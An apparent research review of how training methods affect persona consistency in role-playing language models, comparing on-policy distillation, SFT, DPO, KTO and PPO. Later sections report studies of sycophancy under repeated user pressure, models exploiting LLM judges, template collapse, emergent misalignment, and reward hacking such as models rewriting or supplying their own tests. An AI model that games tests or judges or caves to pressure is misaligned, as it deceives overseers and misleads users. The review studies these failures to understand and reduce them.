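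OSPD's student trained on dialogues of up to 40 turns, but its consistency fell by only 1.1 points between 40 and 60 turns, so its training carried over to somewhat longer dialogues. Xu and colleagues report that every method got worse faster beyond 60 turns.

### The tests suited OSPD

Xu and colleagues tested every model with only the short summary in its prompt. OSPD's student had also trained with the summary, but the SFT model had trained on dialogues with the full profile in the prompt. SFT on the same dialogues with the summary in the prompt instead would have been a fairer comparison.

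With the full profile, the ranking on CharacterBench changes a good deal:

| Method | Summary only | Full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.91 | 3.81 |
| SFT | 3.00 | 4.23 |
| Offline distillation | 3.27 | 4.25 |
| Multi-turn RL | 3.39 | 4.35 |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 4.08 |

OSPD is now the worst of the trained models and RL is the best. Xu and colleagues emphasise that OSPD's score drops the least when the profile is missing. Its drop is 0.39 points smaller than RL's, but 0.27 of that is because OSPD scores lower than RL with the full profile, and only 0.12 is because it scores higher without the profile.

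Abdulhai and colleagues always gave the simulated patient its whole persona, and their patients still drifted. Some of the drift in Xu and colleagues' experiment may instead come from a shortage of facts. When they trained a version without hiding the character's history from the student, it invented contradictory backstory in 23% of 60-turn dialogues, compared with 8% for full OSPD. Better recall of the character would fix invented backstory, but it wouldn't stop a depressed patient from cheering up.

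OSPD's lead isn't just memory of the training profiles, though. On characters it hadn't trained on, from familiar genres, it scored 3.44 and RL scored 3.25. (Qwen may have read about many of these characters in its original training, since they come from published books.)

### How strong was the RL baseline?

Xu and colleagues built the RL baseline themselves. They describe it as PPO with several consistency rewards, but they don't give the reward weights, the discount factor or the length of the training dialogues. If PPO was trained on dialogues much shorter than 40 turns, that alone could explain some of its extra drift. It didn't lack computing time, since it trained for 38.5 hours, compared with 18.6 for OSPD.

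OSPD's lead of 0.12 over PPO on CharacterBench is small enough that tuning could explain it. Xu and colleagues tried several values for each of OSPD's main settings, and many of the alternatives scored between 3.38 and 3.43, close to PPO's 3.39. In each search, the value they chose scored best on CharacterBench. They report no similar search for PPO. On the persona part of a second benchmark, CharacterEval, the two methods score almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.47.

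People preferred OSPD in 43.2% of comparisons and RL in 28.4%, but those dialogues had only five turns. The nine-point gap in consistency at 60 turns is the strongest evidence for OSPD over PPO, but it comes from single training runs, and Xu and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

### The teacher's signal as a reward

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from October 2025, makes it harder to separate the reward from the model's own outputs. The student writes a reply, and a teacher, usually a larger model, grades every token. The grade takes the place of the advantage in an RL update:

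$$A_k = \log \pi_T(y_k\mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})$$

Suppose the student, playing the anxious Casey, has written "Honestly, I can't" and gives the next word, "wait", a probability of 0.5. A teacher that plays Casey more accurately gives it 0.05. The advantage is $\log(0.05/0.5)$, about $-2.3$, so training makes the word less likely. The company implemented this by changing one line of an RL program. A method can therefore be a form of RL without using a reward model or a consistency judge.

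The main practical difference is how much information the grades contain. A judge's 0 for the whole line doesn't show which word went wrong, while the teacher's grades do. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the developers of Qwen3, who raised a small model's score on a maths test to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of RL, and to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. In the company's own experiments, the discount factor was 0, so each token got credit only for its own grade and not for its effect on later tokens. Higher values didn't help, but the experiments didn't include long conversations, where later consequences might matter more.

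But a judge is more useful than a teacher after a slip. Once Casey has said "I can't wait for the big party on", student and teacher may both expect "Saturday", which makes the advantage about zero. The report shows this with a maths puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the teacher penalises the words that lead the student astray but not the wrong final answer that follows from them. If the teacher would also keep talking about the party on Casey's next line, the student never learns to recover. A judge that compares each line with the persona would give every party line a 0.

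Xu and colleagues filter their dialogues because a teacher's probabilities may become unreliable after a line that is badly out of character. The filter also removes the dialogues that would have given the most practice at recovering from such lines. Xu and colleagues think OSPD's long practice dialogues teach the model to recover from minor drift. They may be right, but they don't measure recovery directly.

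### Restoring lost behaviour

Thinking Machines Lab also used the method to undo forgetting. It trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about internal company documents, mixing in 30% general chat to protect the model's other abilities:

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on the 70/30 mix | 36% | 79% |
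| The mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last stage, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B and the prompts were general chat. The student recovered most of its instruction-following and kept what it had learned about the company.

The same report has evidence that training on a model's own text isn't enough by itself. When the company used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on the model's own unselected replies, its IFEval score fell at any practical learning rate. The report's explanation is that the replies match the model's probabilities overall, but each small batch differs slightly by chance. Training on the first batches therefore changes the model, and the remaining replies then come from an earlier version of it. By contrast, a fixed teacher that grades fresh replies keeps pulling the student model back towards the same behaviour.

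These results are about forgetting, and the company didn't measure behaviour over many turns, but a similar method could target drift. The teacher could be the same model with the persona repeated just before its next line, while the student model is given the persona only at the start. This would train the student model to behave as if it had a reminder. It would probably still drift somewhat, since even a full reminder didn't eliminate drift in the experiments with simulated ADHD students.

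The approach may not suit every model. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that a teacher with extra information can help ordinary chat models but harm models that reason at length, because it makes them less likely to stop and reconsider. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the teacher must also be able to teach the student something new and have a way of thinking compatible with the student's.

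### Characters built without RL

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used only DPO and SFT to change the default assistant behaviour of three small models. They trained the models to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and over-apologetic ones. Each character starts as a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

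A larger model follows the list and writes the preferred reply to each prompt. The model being trained answers without the list, and its reply becomes the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, the trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The last stage is SFT on this self-written text, with no reward.

In one of two tests of the characters, Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A separate classifier was then used to identify the character from the reply. On average, it did better with the fully trained models than with any others, including those given their character by a prompt.

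The other test is more relevant to drift. The original model, with no special character, answered a question. The trained model then had to continue from that answer when the user said "Tell me more". These are the classifier's F1 scores for the second reply, where 1 is perfect identification:

| Model | DPO only | DPO, then SFT on self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
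| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

This is a small test of recovery, because the model has to return to character after an out-of-character conversation. SFT on self-written text clearly improved recovery. That counts against the idea that imitation can't teach a model to return to character, though the extra stage also meant extra training. Maiya and colleagues didn't train a version on the same amount of text from another model, so they can't tell whether the improvement came from using the model's own text.

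Neither test goes beyond two turns. The characters are also in the model's parameters from the start, so the model doesn't need to recall a prompt from 50 turns earlier. In his textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert suggests that character training alone may not be enough to counter gradual drift in sensitive conversations.

### The same loss with fresh or stored replies

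Preference methods allow a cleaner test of whether the source of the text matters, because a trainer can use the same loss on the model's own outputs and on text from elsewhere. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) does this with DPO, KTO and GRPO.

The offline versions were trained on replies written by other models. For the online versions, Llama 3 8B wrote eight new replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Llama generated a new set after every 1,024 prompts. The same reward model had picked the offline pairs in much the same way. KTO treated the two replies in each pair as separate good and bad examples. On AlpacaEval-2, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline ones.

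This is weaker evidence for training on the model's own text than it first appears, because the online versions also updated their reference model every round, while the offline versions kept the original one. Liu and colleagues then tried a "humanline" version, which keeps the stored replies but regularly replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. It also limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. With these changes, all three methods did about as well on stored replies as on fresh ones. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference.

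However, the results were much worse when Liu and colleagues trained on the quarter of the stored text to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability. So replies may not have to come from the model itself, as long as it could plausibly have written them.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with prospect theory. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and they argue that PPO's clipping imitates this bias. They acknowledge that this relies on an important assumption that findings about gambles with money also apply to text. The practical result doesn't depend on the theory, and it also held in mathematics, where a humanline version of GRPO matched the ordinary one while generating new replies 64 times less often.

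Other studies disagree about what online training adds:

- *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found an online advantage even when both kinds of training had moved the model equally far in KL divergence. Offline training made models better at telling good replies from bad ones, while on-policy training made them better at writing good ones. A model could learn to recognise that Casey wouldn't look forward to a party and still write the line.
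- Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, traces much of the advantage of repeated rounds of DPO to the separate preference model that scores the new replies. Building that model's judgements into offline training gave comparable results in about 42% less time.
- *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that the kind of data a model needs changes as training goes on.

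Zhang's result supports the judge as the explanation, while Liu and colleagues' result supports the moving reference. Liu and colleagues scored single answers, so their experiments can't show which matters at turn 40.

### Why did KTO make personas worse?

In experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues, simulated patients and students were less consistent after KTO than with the SFT model it started from. Any explanation is conjecture, because the paper gives too few details of the training to test one.

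Offline data alone is a poor explanation for why offline KTO ended up below its own starting point. Liu and colleagues' results give a reason for it to do worse than online KTO, but not for it to do worse than before training. Shea and Yu also succeeded with a fixed dataset, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding DPO on pairs of consistent and inconsistent replies raised SFT's CharacterBench score from 3.00 to 3.15.

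Unfamiliar text doesn't explain much either. Gemma and Mistral generated some of the conversations, so Llama might have assigned them low probability at first, but it had already been trained on the same conversations with SFT before KTO began.

A third possibility is that KTO shifted probability onto replies that no one had labelled. Suppose the dataset has one good and one bad reply to a question about Casey's weekend, and the model also sometimes writes another bad reply that isn't in the dataset:

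| Casey's reply | Label | Before KTO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous about the weekend | Desirable | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Excited about a party | Undesirable | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Excited about a group hiking trip | None | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Consistency has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30. Yet with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, the average KTO loss has improved from 0.500 to 0.484, because the large drop in the party reply's probability lowers the loss more than the smaller drop in the nervous reply's probability raises it. Training wouldn't normally make the nervous reply less likely if it could adjust each reply separately. But replies share parameters and many of the same words, so making one less likely can do the same to another.

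In online training, the model would write the hiking reply about two times in three, the judge would reject it, and the next update would make that reply less likely. Maiya and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their DPO stage by adding a small SFT loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred replies.

Abdulhai and colleagues could check this explanation by measuring whether the in-character lines in their dataset became less likely during KTO. They could also run KTO again on the model's own replies, with fresh labels from the same judge. If KTO then scored close to PPO, the fixed dataset was probably the main problem. If the score still fell, the labels or settings would be more likely causes.

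### SFT on replies that pass the judge

The missing control is SFT on only the replies a judge approves. The mathematics shows how close this can come to RL. Suppose the model writes new replies, a judge gives each a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, and SFT trains on those that score 1. If $p$ is the share that passes, the direction of the update is

$$\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

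This is the REINFORCE update, apart from the factor $1/p$, which only changes the step size. Filtered SFT is a simple kind of RL if the model writes new replies after every step.

The same formula shows what penalties for bad replies add. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward gives rejected replies a negative score, but it doesn't change the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

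The probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1, so when a model trains on its own outputs, the effect of penalties averages to zero. They can make training less noisy, but they don't change its average direction. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that learning only from correct replies preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. With a fixed dataset the average isn't zero, so penalties do change the direction, as in the hiking example.

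The useful comparison is therefore between filtering stored replies once and filtering new ones throughout training. In *Retaining by Doing*, that choice made a large difference to forgetting. None of the persona studies discussed here makes this comparison for drift. OSPD comes closest with its filter, but most of its training signal comes from the teacher's probabilities.

A proper test could start from one SFT model and train three copies with the same judge and the same amount of computing time:

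| Training | Text | What success at late turns would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT | Stored conversations | The judge's selection is enough |
| Filtered SFT | New full dialogues each round | The model also needs to practise on its own dialogues |
| PPO | New full dialogues each round | If only this works, something else in PPO matters, such as credit across turns |

The filter should select individual lines rather than whole dialogues, so that the researchers could leave bad lines in the conversation history and train only on the good lines that follow them. This would give the model examples of recovering from mistakes.

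They would also need to make up for a shortage of examples from late in the conversation. The untrained patient breaks character most often there, so a simple filter would remove the most training data where it is most needed.

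## When does reinforcement learning make behaviour less stable?

Even if PPO outperformed filtered SFT in a fair comparison, it would make a model more stable only in what the reward measures. A reward for agreeable replies can teach an assistant to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and a reward for staying in character can teach a model playing a patient to repeat a few safe lines. RL training can also break down partway through, and training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour well outside that task.

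### Giving way to a persistent user

Standard RLHF rewards single replies, but the effect of a slight preference for agreement can add up over a long conversation. If giving way to an objection gets $\Delta$ more reward than standing firm, the optimal model under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the original odds of giving way by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose an assistant gives way to 1% of objections before RLHF, and the reward model scores giving way 0.11 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds triple and the rate rises to 2.9%. Over 25 independent objections, the chance that the assistant gives way at least once rises from 22% to 53%.

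In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analyse how a bias in people's comparisons can pass into a reward model and then into the language model trained with it. They describe the earlier evidence for this as mostly observational.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, which pressures a model for five turns. In its debates, the model defends an assigned position while the user repeats the same objection without giving a reason. After one objection, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (the model before any chat training) held its position 94% of the time and the chat version 45%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 71% and 15%. The effect largely disappeared in bigger models, and all the chat models with 14 billion parameters or more held their position at least 97% of the time.

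Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplifies sycophancy. Their comparison of base and chat models can't show whether SFT or preference training was responsible, because the chat models had both. Base models also tended to repeat the same output turn after turn, which counts as holding firm. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never offers a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignored good arguments would score as well as one that resisted bad ones.

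Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the pressure to 25 turns. A language model plays a mistaken user who adapts each argument to the last reply, and the conversation ends if the tested model asserts the user's false belief or stereotype as true. These are the percentages of conversations that had ended this way:

| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
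|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Base | 68 | 77 | 5 | 8 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 57 | 90 | 17 | 44 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 57 | 88 | 25 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

These totals are cumulative, so they can't fall as conversations get longer, but the risk at each turn can. Of the false-belief conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 was still holding out after turn 5, 34% collapsed by turn 10. Of those in which it was still holding out after turn 20, only 7% collapsed by turn 25. The risk may have fallen only because the model gave in early in the easiest cases, but these figures aren't evidence that its resistance keeps wearing away.

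The base model's low stereotype figures are not good evidence that chat training caused the problem. Tang and colleagues warn that its replies were repetitive and barely engaged with the user. In the false-belief test, the base model failed to state the correct position at the start in 52% of cases, which the table includes as collapses.

Training a model to reason doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower sycophancy. The reasoning version of OLMo 3, Think, gave way to stereotypes more often than Instruct. Huang and Cai (2026) found a similar split in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* when they challenged the two models' moral judgements. Training made Instruct give way less often and Think more often, with each rate changing by about 0.15 or less. But in SYCON-Bench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-r1 held out longer than DeepSeek-v3 in all three of the benchmark's scenarios.

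### Which training stage is responsible?

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, which allows a better test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B dropped a correct multiple-choice answer after one objection. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. It changed little during the last stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

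The DPO data didn't favour agreement. The preferred replies agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the replies. For half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected writers give to reply $y$. Training on it makes the student more like one writer and less like the other, including in situations the data never covers. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, so giving way would have an implied reward of about $\log 22.5 \approx 3.1$.

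Swapping the labels supports this explanation. When trained on this half of the data, the student gave way 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the labels swapped. A practical remedy is to take both kinds of reply from models that are about equally sycophantic. The other half of the data, whose replies came from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

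KTO and the other contrastive methods that Blank and colleagues tried raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the preferred replies alone raised it less than half as much. This is some evidence for SFT, but not against on-policy RL, since all of these methods used a fixed dataset.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested copies of three models with three benchmarks, and argue that most sycophancy is already present by the end of SFT. DPO or a similar method raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Two of the models also had an RLVR stage, and these are their scores, where higher is more sycophantic:

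| Behaviour | Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The RLVR column is the closest thing here to a test of RL itself. Scores rose in five of six cases, mostly by very little. OLMo's large rise of 11.7 points on opinions is hard to explain, because a reward for checkable answers doesn't measure agreement with opinions.

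Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found the problem at the SFT stage. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Tülu 3 changed its answers most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while an older OLMo model changed its answers more often after each stage.

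A low rate of changed answers can mislead, because a model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion shifts the log-odds by at least the lead that its own answer had. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 3 would switch a model with a lead of 2 but not one with a lead of 5, even though it influences both equally. Chat training made these leads two to twenty times larger, but this often didn't stop models from switching under conversational pressure. When the user named a wrong answer in the second turn, the chat models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, and the older OLMo models switched on every question they had been surest about.

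One of Huang and Cai's results does separate RL from SFT. They recorded which questions each model gave way on under pressure, beyond what its behaviour without pressure would predict. For models trained with SFT and DPO, the base model's record explained at most 15% of the remaining variation. For five OLMo 3 models trained from the base by RL alone, it explained 33% to 94%, though on a slightly different version of the measure. This fits the evidence that RL changes a model less than SFT does, and here RL also preserved the base model's weak points.

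A reward over the whole conversation seems the natural remedy, because it could credit the assistant for keeping a correct answer until the user gives a good reason to change it. None of these studies trains a model that way. REFUEL comes closest, but no one was pressuring that model to change its answers.

### Pleasing the judge

Using a judge's scores to reward a simulated person has its own weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to write the next line of everyday conversations between people. In the RL versions, a judge scored how well each line matched the meaning and information in the real person's reply, and these scores rose throughout training.

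Gandhi and colleagues then measured the average log-probability the model gave to real replies, and asked two people to choose between the model's line and the real one:

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | People chose the model's line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| RL with a judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| RL with a judge, reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
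| Reasoning trained to predict real replies | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The log-probabilities favour SFT because it trains on them directly, but the human choices don't have this bias. The judge-trained models wrote long, over-accommodating lines full of affirmations and extra details. Having the models reason before replying raised the judge's score further, from about 1.4 to 1.8 out of 2, but made real replies far less probable.

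This result is worse than any in the persona studies, partly because the judge was another copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model and the KL penalty was only 0.001. Abdulhai and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter judge, which should be harder to fool, but large judges can still be fooled. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding a model in training after its answers had shrunk to openers such as "Solution".

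The last row of the table shows a remedy that still uses a form of RL. The model writes some reasoning $z$ before the reply, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big] \le \log p(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is what the person really said and $x$ is the conversation so far. Reasoning earns more reward when it makes the real reply more probable, so there is no judge to please. For a simulated patient, this would require transcripts of real patients.

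Exploits also depend on what the model already tends to do. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with deliberately biased judges learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. Training with a judge that favoured self-praise lowered a model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 47.4 to 36.1. In the other two settings, according to the paper, the favoured behaviour was too rare for RL to find. Repeating a persona is not rare in simulated dialogue, so RL could easily find that exploit, and the PPO patients' low ratings for adaptivity may be a sign that it did.

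RLHF generally seems to cause some loss of variety in a model's outputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but made outputs much less varied. For example, a model playing therapy patients could stay in character with an unfamiliar therapist but make all the patients sound alike.

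Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly pass an empty line 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three pass it only 0.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the figure is still 20%. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the same openers fooled many strong judges, so shared errors are a real possibility. A rule against repetition, like the one in ProfileSim's reward, doesn't depend on a judge.

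### Collapse into templates

RL over many turns can also fail during training. *RAGEN* (2025) describes experiments in which language models learned small multi-turn tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Scores improved at first and then collapsed. In another task, a choice between gambles, models early in training reasoned in varied ways about what each option's name might imply, but later they repeated almost the same text every time. The paper calls this the "Echo Trap" and attributes it to RL repeatedly reinforcing whatever phrasing happened to earn a reward, which leaves less and less variety to learn from.

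PPO's value function could delay the collapse but didn't prevent the decline in reasoning. The paper's proposed remedy includes training mainly on tasks where the reward varies a lot between attempts.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a form of instability that is harder to notice, called *template collapse*. The model's reasoning still varies across attempts at the same task but no longer depends on the task. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, stays high and so doesn't reveal the problem.

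*RAGEN-2* explains this failure as the result of two forces in training. One comes from differences in reward and depends on the task, while the other comes from general restraints that are the same for every task. When rewards barely differ, the first force weakens and the second dominates. A KL penalty is normally one of these restraints, so it could contribute to this failure even though it protects against some others.

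A successful persona run would eventually reach this condition. A reward of 0 or 1 with average $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half the lines pass but only 0.006 at 0.994, the average score of the simulated students that Abdulhai and colleagues trained with PPO. Further training would give such a model very little information about its individual personas. It is unknown whether this happened to those students, but an experimenter could check by giving a judge a line and two personas and asking which persona the line belongs to. If the lines pass as consistent but the judge can't match them to their personas, the model has learned to play a generic student.

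### Narrow training that changes the whole character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning on insecure code could make a chat model misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect now known as *emergent misalignment*. RL is therefore not the only kind of training that can broadly change a model's character.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments with both SFT and RL in related domains, including insecure code and bad health, legal and car-maintenance advice. In SFT the model copied incorrect answers, while in RL a grader rewarded incorrect answers that the model wrote itself. Both methods produced emergent misalignment. With RL, the effect was stronger in a model trained only to be helpful than in one with safety training, a pattern that SFT didn't show. The paper suggests that the starting model matters more in on-policy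 training because the grader can only reward replies that the model produces.

Supervised fine-tuning learns from full written answers, which carry far more information than the single scores used in reinforcement learning, so equal numbers of examples wouldn't mean equal training. This makes the two methods hard to compare directly, but the result is still evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning is safe because it stays close to the starting model.

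Stopping SFT early offers some protection against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, checked models throughout fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping earlier avoided it and kept 93% of task performance on average. In medical training, where the task was closer to the misbehaviour, early stopping avoided misalignment in only 67% of cases.

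RL can produce similar problems even when no one deliberately rewards bad behaviour. In *reward hacking*, a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as rewriting the tests that check its code. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models that learn to reward hack can go on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage.

Even firm character training may not protect a model from such a reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, using both SFT and RL, and then ran RL that rewarded breaking the constitution's rules. In one experiment, RL rewarded answering harmful requests in a particular format. After 60 steps, the original model did so 82% of the time and the character-trained models did so 60% of the time. After 120 steps there was little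 difference. In a second experiment, the character-trained models learned to cheat on coding tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution at the same time didn't reduce the cheating.

Parts of the character survived. The models still cheated less than the original on a different kind of task, and they lied only slightly more than before, so the rewarded behaviour changed much more than the rest. Khursheed and colleagues also cite work in which models trained by RL towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a baseline with the same amount of compute. This suggests that RL can also make a character more durable.

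A KL penalty is the best-supported remedy for reward hacking here. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained by RL on coding tasks could pass by supplying its own test function, and it cheated up to 49.8% of the time without the penalty. The KL penalty, which discouraged moving away from the original model's default persona, suppressed the cheating and kept the gains in accuracy.

The formula for the ideal penalised model shows which exploits the penalty can stop. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the original model would use the exploit once in a million replies, the ideal trained model still uses it in only about 2%, but if the original model would use it in 10% of replies, the trained model uses it almost every time. The penalty is therefore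 good at blocking rare exploits and much worse at blocking common habits, such as agreeing with the user.

The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model's persona. If the penalty pulled every reply towards the default assistant, a model playing a depressed patient would become more cheerful. For assigned personas, the reference should be the original model with the same persona in its prompt, even though this also preserves some of the original model's drift.

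### Does strong RL go beyond any persona?

A forum post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, argues that these failures could become different in kind as RL gets stronger. In its example, a model has learned to predict three people: rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. SFT makes the model sound more like Alice and less like Larry, without removing its ability to imitate Larry. Weak RL may do much the same. Strong RL, the post argues, finds whatever strategy earns the reward, even one that matches no one the model learned to imitate. As evidence, the post notes that a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful under heavy RL.

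If this is right, RL could keep a persona stable up to a point and then destroy it. The one-word answers that satisfied a judge fit this argument, because no sensible character would give them. The repeated templates in *RAGEN* fit it too. The judge-trained models that assigned very low probability to real human replies may also fit, although their verbose, over-accommodating lines are also a familiar chatbot style.

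Other results fit it less well. The emergent misalignment that followed RL looks more like a move towards Larry, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that training may draw on something already present in the model. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained to break their constitution also kept reasoning in its terms. They behaved like a character making excuses, rather than like a new persona or a model without one. 92% of their harmful answers came after an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL.

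The evidence about unreadable reasoning is also indirect. If the reward depends only on the final reply, nothing keeps the reasoning human-like, but a judge could still penalise replies that don't fit the persona. A model playing a patient could therefore produce unreadable reasoning and still reply as a patient would.

The choice of reward also seems to matter, not just the strength of RL. Starting from the same model, Gandhi and colleagues got unnatural dialogue when RL rewarded a judge's score and more natural dialogue when it rewarded predicting real people. The post raises the questions of where the transition would occur and how to measure it. One way to measure it would be to train a persona model in two long RL runs, one with a weak KL penalty and one with a strong one, and save copies throughout. People who never supplied the reward would then read whole conversations from each copy.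 If the argument is right, the judge's score should keep rising after those readers stop recognising a person.
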